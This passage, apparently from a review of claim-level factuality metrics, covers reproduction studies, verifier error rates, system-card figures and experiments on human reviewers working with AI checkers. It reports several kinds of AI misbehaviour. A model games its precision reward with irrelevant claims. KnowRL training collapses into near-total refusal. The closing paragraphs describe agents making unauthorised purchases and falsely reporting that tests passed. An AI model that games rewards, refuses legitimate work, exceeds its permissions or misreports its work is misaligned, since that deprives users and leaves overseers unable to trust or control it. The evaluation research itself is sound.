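In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported trying to reproduce this method and four others. For their common benchmark, they trained the same Llama model with each method, using the same prompts and verifier throughout. No method substantially improved on the untrained model. The table compares their precision figures for FactGRPO with the published ones. Training starts with a supervised stage, in which the model imitates selected answers, followed by reinforcement learning.

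| | Untrained | After supervised stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, published | 25.9% | 36.5% | 47.1% |
| Biographies, reproduced | 35.1% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| Alpaca-Fact, published | 60.2% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| Alpaca-Fact, reproduced | 61.8% | 61.6% | 62.4% |

The reproduction ran only 400 steps of reinforcement learning, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The average reward hardly rose. Amatya and colleagues accept that the result doesn't show what the full method would achieve.

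But the missing steps can't be the whole explanation. The supervised stage alone added about 10 points on both sets of prompts in the original and nothing in the reproduction, even though the reproduction used the data that Chen and colleagues released. The difference may come from training only an add-on or from how the two teams measured precision, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

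Amatya and colleagues also report that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and describe this as the model exploiting its reward. The reward did rise with the number of such claims, but the 36% doesn't show that training taught the model to make them. Among the models that wrote at length, the share ranged from FactGRPO's 36% to 46%. FactGRPO averaged about 1.1 such claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact it was slightly worse than the untrained model, with 4.4 against 4.0. The win rates that Chen and colleagues measured after full training are better evidence that a reward for precision leads to irrelevant answers.

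The evidence from KnowRL is clearer. Its reward favours refusing whenever the model is less than two-thirds sure of an answer. In four of Amatya and colleagues' first runs, refusals reached 97 to 100% by the final fifth of training. One run went from 7% in the first fifth to 34% in the third and 93% in the fourth. The exception, which refused almost nothing, was a run that followed the published settings and began with the supervised stage that KnowRL's developers recommend. The released model may have collapsed in a similar way, but nobody outside the original team can check how they trained it.

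FAITH's one-word answers, by contrast, were already present after the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning didn't change their length. The reproduction didn't test the complete system because it omitted FAITH's final stage, which retrieves evidence to correct answers.

Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. They used a single model with 8 billion parameters, and had to replace some unavailable original components with their own. Their results are good reason to doubt the published gains, but not to conclude that training on claim scores can't work.

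### What the repairs cost

For models that wrote long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. The human audit showed that some of this drop came from the filter's errors. The filter also increases the advantage of short answers. FAITH's one-word answers contained almost nothing to remove, so its lead over the untrained model on biographies grew from 2 points to 9 and became statistically significant. An evaluator who adds a relevance filter therefore also needs F1@K or a similar measure.

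The score also depends on how the claims removed by the filter are counted. Leaving them out gives a score of 100% to a response with one relevant true claim and twenty irrelevant ones. Counting them as failures lowers that score to about 5%, but it also penalizes a harmless aside as much as a falsehood.

Core needs many more comparisons than an ordinary checker. It has to test 870 ordered pairs to find which of 30 claims entail one another, although a small model can do this in parallel with little compute. A person or a language model also has to write the list of trivial statements for each subject. On ordinary answers to medical questions, Core lowered SAFE's score from 83.4% to 71.3%, a much bigger change than on biographies. Nobody checked whether the claims it removed from the medical answers were uninformative.

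Core can also undo some of the splitting. From a chain of claims about the astronaut Michael Collins, it may keep only the most detailed one, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the year were wrong, the whole claim would fail. This makes it harder to raise a score by padding, but it gives an editor less help in finding the error.

Checking the order of events requires an extra sorting step and helps only with narratives. It wouldn't detect a false suggestion that one event caused another if the events were in the right order, or show that the response had buried a warning near the end. A judge that reads the whole response can in principle notice both, and with a single prompt it did almost as well as DoveScore on MontageLie. Its verdict is harder to audit than a list of claims, so it works better as a supplement to claim-by-claim scoring than as a replacement.

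When Chen and colleagues added the relevance bonus to the precision reward during training, precision fell by only 1.6 points and the win rate rose by almost 11. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related combination, which includes a model of human preferences to maintain general quality and a penalty for overlong or redundant answers. A length penalty discourages padding, but one that is too strong favors the short answers that F1@K was meant to prevent. The model may also learn to write whatever scores highly with any judge added to the reward. Developers therefore need at least one test that played no part in training, preferably with people reading some of the answers.

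## What a supervisor can and cannot conclude from the score

A supervisor here is anyone responsible for what an AI system tells people, such as an editor who publishes its answers or a hospital manager who buys a chatbot. Supervisors can use claim-level scores to choose a system, watch for changes in it, decide which claims a person should check, and decide whether an answer can be sent without anyone reading it first. A score that is good enough for one of these decisions can be nearly useless for another.

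### Choosing between systems

A score is good evidence that one system is more accurate than another if both answered the same prompts, the same verifier checked them in the same session, and the gap is bigger than the shift that a different judge or evidence source would cause. Even then, the claim-level rate alone may not settle the choice. For the four models in their news benchmark, Wilde and colleagues published other measures alongside the false-claim rates given earlier:

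| Model | Claims per response | False claims | Responses with a false claim | Source quality (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 78.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 81.5 |

GPT-5.5 has by far the lowest error rate, both per claim and per response. Grok has a lower error rate per claim than Claude but a higher one per response, because it makes more claims in each response. The 1.8-point gap between their response-level rates could be chance, even with 3,135 prompts, so a buyer has little reason to prefer either for its accuracy. Claude cited the best sources but had the highest share of false claims, so good citations are not a substitute for checking the claims.

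The main concern when comparing systems is verifier error that affects them unequally, because it can give the better system the lower score. A buyer can test for this by having people label a sample of claims from each finalist, including claims that the verifier accepted. The prompts should also resemble the intended use, since accuracy on political news is weak evidence of accuracy on drug doses.

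### What developers publish

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 gave error rates for two faster models as well as for o3 and gpt-5-thinking. From GPT-4o to its successor gpt-5-main, the share of wrong claims fell by about a quarter, from 12.9% to 9.6%, and the share of responses with a major error fell by 44%, from 20.6% to 11.6%. According to OpenAI's chart, the number of correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9, so shorter answers probably explain part of the response-level improvement.

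To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge extracted claims. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and manual inspection of the disagreements showed that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. These results are hard to reconcile with the published rates if the sample was typical. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims wrong, so for disagreement to reach 25%, at least 12% of all claims must have been ones that the grader accepted and people marked wrong. Yet OpenAI's account suggests that most disagreements went the other way. The sample probably contained unusually many doubtful claims, in which case the 75% can't be used to calculate an error rate for ordinary ones.

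The 2026 cards concentrate on difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it makes more claims per response. The 23% figure can be literally true only if fewer than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so it may mean that each claim was 23% less likely to be wrong. In that case, about a quarter more claims per response would explain the difference between the two figures, if faulty responses contained as many errors on average as before.

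OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the faster model in the same series, gives both claim-level and response-level rates for three sets of prompts: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The model improved on its predecessor on all three, especially the last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) replaces the claim-level rate with a test of whether the model repeats the error a user had flagged. It still reports the response-level rate, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

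Both of these cards warn that their rates do not estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use. A supervisor can therefore take the rates as evidence that a new model handles hard cases better, but not as a forecast of its error rate at work. The hallucination sections of the three cards do not describe any check of the grader against people. OpenAI may be relying on the 2025 check, but if the grader has changed since then, it would need a new one.

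Developers also publish scores on short-answer questions, but these scores don't show how often a long response contains a false claim. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

### Watching one system over time

A falling score is evidence that a system has got worse only if the prompts, splitter, verifier and evidence have stayed the same. As a control, the evaluator can rescore a saved batch of old responses each month. Since those responses are fixed, any change in their score means the measurement has changed.

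Small changes in the verifier matter most when the system is already accurate. Suppose 1% of a system's claims are false, and the verifier catches 70% of these and never rejects a true claim. The reported error rate is then 0.7%. If an update to the verifier makes it also reject 1% of true claims, the reported rate rises to about 1.7%, and the system seems more than twice as unreliable.

Fixed prompts eventually stop resembling what users ask. Wilde and colleagues therefore combine 2,063 fixed prompts with 1,072 about current events, and refresh about 500 prompts each month. If the score falls only on the new prompts, the month's news may have been harder to get right. A monthly sample of 500 responses detects only large changes. A rise in the response-level error rate from 8.9% to 12% between two such samples could be due to chance.

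Test sets made from old failures should in theory give any new model a small advantage, as the blogger thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5*. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on 10% of prompts and share half of these failures. On a test made from the older model's failures, the older model fails every time and the newer one fails half the time, although they are equally reliable. Running the older model again would reduce this effect, because it may get some of the prompts right the second time. But the test would still contain none of the prompts on which only the newer model fails. Such a test is useful for checking whether known errors have gone away, but the supervisor also needs a random sample of current traffic.

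### Deciding which claims a person should check

The verifier flags the claims it rejects. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and the verifier accepts 95% of true claims (a sensitivity of 0.95) and rejects 70% of false ones (a specificity of 0.70). On average, it flags 35 false claims and 47.5 true ones, so 42% of the flagged claims are false. Of the 917.5 claims it accepts, 15 are false, or 1.6%.

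These flags would save a reviewer a lot of time. A reviewer would find one error in every 20 claims by reading at random, and one in every 2.4 by reading only flagged claims. But deleting every flagged claim unread would remove more true claims than false ones, and even a reviewer who judged every flagged claim correctly would miss the 15 errors that the verifier accepted.

The next table keeps the verifier the same and changes only the share of the system's claims that are false.

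| Share of claims that are false | Flagged per 1,000 | False among flagged | False among accepted | Flagged claims read per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 78% | 7.3% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 82.5 | 42% | 1.6% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 56.5 | 12% | 0.3% | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 50.7 | 1.4% | 0.03% | 72 |

As the system makes fewer errors, accepted claims are more likely to be true, but a larger share of the flags are false alarms. At an error rate of 1%, seven out of eight flags are false alarms, and a reviewer who sees that many may stop reading them carefully. The number of flags hardly falls as the error rate drops below 1%, because almost all of them come from true claims. To keep the share of correct flags at around 41% when only 1% of claims are false, the verifier would have to accept 99% of true claims instead of 95% and still catch 70% of the false ones.

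Reading flagged claims is still better than reading claims at random. At an error rate of 1%, a supervisor must read on average 100 randomly chosen claims to find one error, but only eight flagged claims, a bigger reduction than at 5%. Whether finding an error is worth reading eight claims depends on the harm the error could do.

A supervisor can't take the sensitivity and specificity for this calculation from just any test set. In Wilde and colleagues' test, the automatic judge accepted about three quarters of the claims that experts considered true and rejected about three quarters of those they considered false. If it rejected a quarter of true claims in ordinary use, it would have marked at least a fifth of every model's claims false, but it marked only between 0.85% and 4.3%. The test claims must therefore have been much harder to judge than typical ones. A safer method is to have people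 check perhaps 100 flagged claims from the system's real output and count how many are false.

The accepted claims need a random check too, because people who review only flagged claims can't correct false ones that were accepted. A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If 1.6% of accepted claims are false, a random sample of 100 still has about a one-in-five chance of containing no errors. It takes about 300 sampled claims with no errors to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

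The order of review should also depend on how much harm an error could cause, so a drug dose with a 12% chance of being wrong should come before the name of a statistical test with a 40% chance.

### How people use the verdicts

The calculation assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly and that seeing the verifier's output doesn't affect the decision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions at Google DeepMind. Paid raters judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. A separate AI model, which could search the web, split each sentence into claims, found evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran this model 50 times per sentence and took its confidence to be the share of runs that agreed with the majority. They then compared the verdicts with labels from high-quality human raters.

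The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of showing the AI's work to raters, each with a separate group, and compared them with an unassisted group. Unassisted raters were right on 69.3% of the low-confidence sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine. The gain came mainly from sentences the AI had got right, where raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the AI had got wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the quotations and 64.0% with them, a difference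 that could be chance.

When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and its verdict on each claim, they were right about 86% of the time if the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters if it was wrong. If overall accuracy stayed near 69%, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong must have fallen to between 40 and 50%. Adding a confidence score didn't solve the problem, although the scores were fairly well calibrated and the raters had read warnings that the verdict could be wrong. These results measure how much raters relied on the AI in their decisions, which may differ from how much they would say they trust it.

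The combined system reached 91.3% with majority voting and quotations shown to the raters. Practice may explain part of the two-point gain over the unassisted version, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round and the raters improved between rounds. In a later round, individual raters working unassisted were right 82.7% of the time across all sentences. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the full analysis with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A review screen that helps new staff may therefore need to change once they are experienced.

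Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that nobody reviewed. The published figures imply that the AI misjudged roughly 125 of the 1,638 high-confidence sentences, and that the assisted raters misjudged about 43 of the other 280. A better review screen could not have corrected the 125.

Later tests on a wider range of tasks were less successful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used confidence to combine human answers with GPT-5-mini's, which raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which items these were. On items where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI was right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically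 significant, when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into parts and asking people about the uncertain parts. This raised accuracy by 10 points on a set of factual search questions but did not raise it on tests of spotting deception. The low-confidence group contained only about 30 of the factual questions, so the 10-point gain amounts to three answers at most.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. When the Sonnet model was wrong, a majority of three unassisted raters was right 36.7% of the time. With help from Sonnet, which showed its three most likely answers in random order, this fell to 20.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help, 61.7% with it), so a supervisor who looked only at the total would have missed that raters corrected far fewer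 of the model's errors. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points. The assistant could not search the web, which may explain much of that drop, and Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the changes.

They also tested 260 ways of deciding whether to use the human or the AI answer. On average, the best rule in each case was 0.3 points less accurate than always using whichever source was better overall. Picking a correct answer whenever either source had one would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%, so the raters knew things the model didn't.

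Jain and colleagues probably succeeded because they had a single task, a search-based checker with well-calibrated confidence, and a group of sentences on which people were clearly better than the AI. A supervisor should check for those conditions before relying on a similar system. The results also suggest that reviewers should see the evidence first and the verdict later, if at all. None of these experiments tested coloured highlights in the text of an answer, which might affect readers differently from a list of claims and verdicts.

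### Releasing an answer unread

A system's average score is weak evidence about any single answer. A score for the answer itself is better, but even full marks can leave a considerable risk. With the verifier from the review example and an error rate of 5%, 1.6% of accepted claims are false. If an answer has 20 claims and the verifier accepts them all, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − 0.0163)²⁰ = 0.28

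assuming independent errors. Without any checking it would be 64%, so the check helps a lot, but more than a quarter of the answers with a perfect score would still contain an error. Only 18% of answers would get a perfect score, and people would have to read the rest. At an error rate of 1%, 31% of answers would pass and 6% of those would contain a false claim.

Real errors cluster to some extent. If errors in the news benchmark were independent, about 11% of GPT-5.5's responses and 53% of Claude Opus 4.7's would contain a false claim, compared with the reported 8.9% and 41.1%. The 28% may therefore be somewhat too high. The verifier's mistakes can cluster too, especially if it gets the same facts wrong as the model that wrote the answer. False acceptances matter most here because no person reviews the answer before it reaches the reader. Conformal filtering can limit how often released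 answers contain an error, but only on average.

Whether to release an answer unread depends on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose 8.9% of answers contain a false claim, a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones, and reading an answer costs $4, as in the 2023 FActScore study. Reviewing every answer then costs about $64 for each faulty one caught. That is cheap for advice on medicines and probably too expensive for film summaries. The factual score provides only the 8.9% figure.

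### What a factual score leaves out

Most claim-level scores don't measure how severe an error is or what an answer omits. Harm weights like VetScore's can help account for severity, and a list of what the answer should contain can help catch omissions.

Reasoning can fail even when all the premises are true. Suppose an answer reports that 80% of patients who took a drug recovered within a week and concludes that the drug works. If 80% of untreated patients also recover within a week, the figure doesn't support the conclusion. A splitter may list the conclusion as one claim among ten, so rejecting it lowers the score by only 10 points, although it is the part the patient will act on. If the splitter treats the conclusion as an opinion and omits it, the answer can score 100%.

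Advice causes a similar problem. "Wait a few days before seeing a doctor" is neither true nor false, so a splitter that extracts only verifiable claims will leave it out. OpenAI tests health advice separately with HealthBench, which grades answers against lists of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

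Factual scores also miss what a system does with tools. An agent could buy something without permission and still make only true claims when it reports the purchase. In simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, OpenAI recorded unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for Astra. When the models had instructions about when to ask for confirmation, as they do by default for users, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%.

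A system can also make false statements about its own work, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed". OpenAI tested for this with coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, and at the highest reasoning setting Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. A verifier that searches the web can't check such a statement without the log of what the system did.
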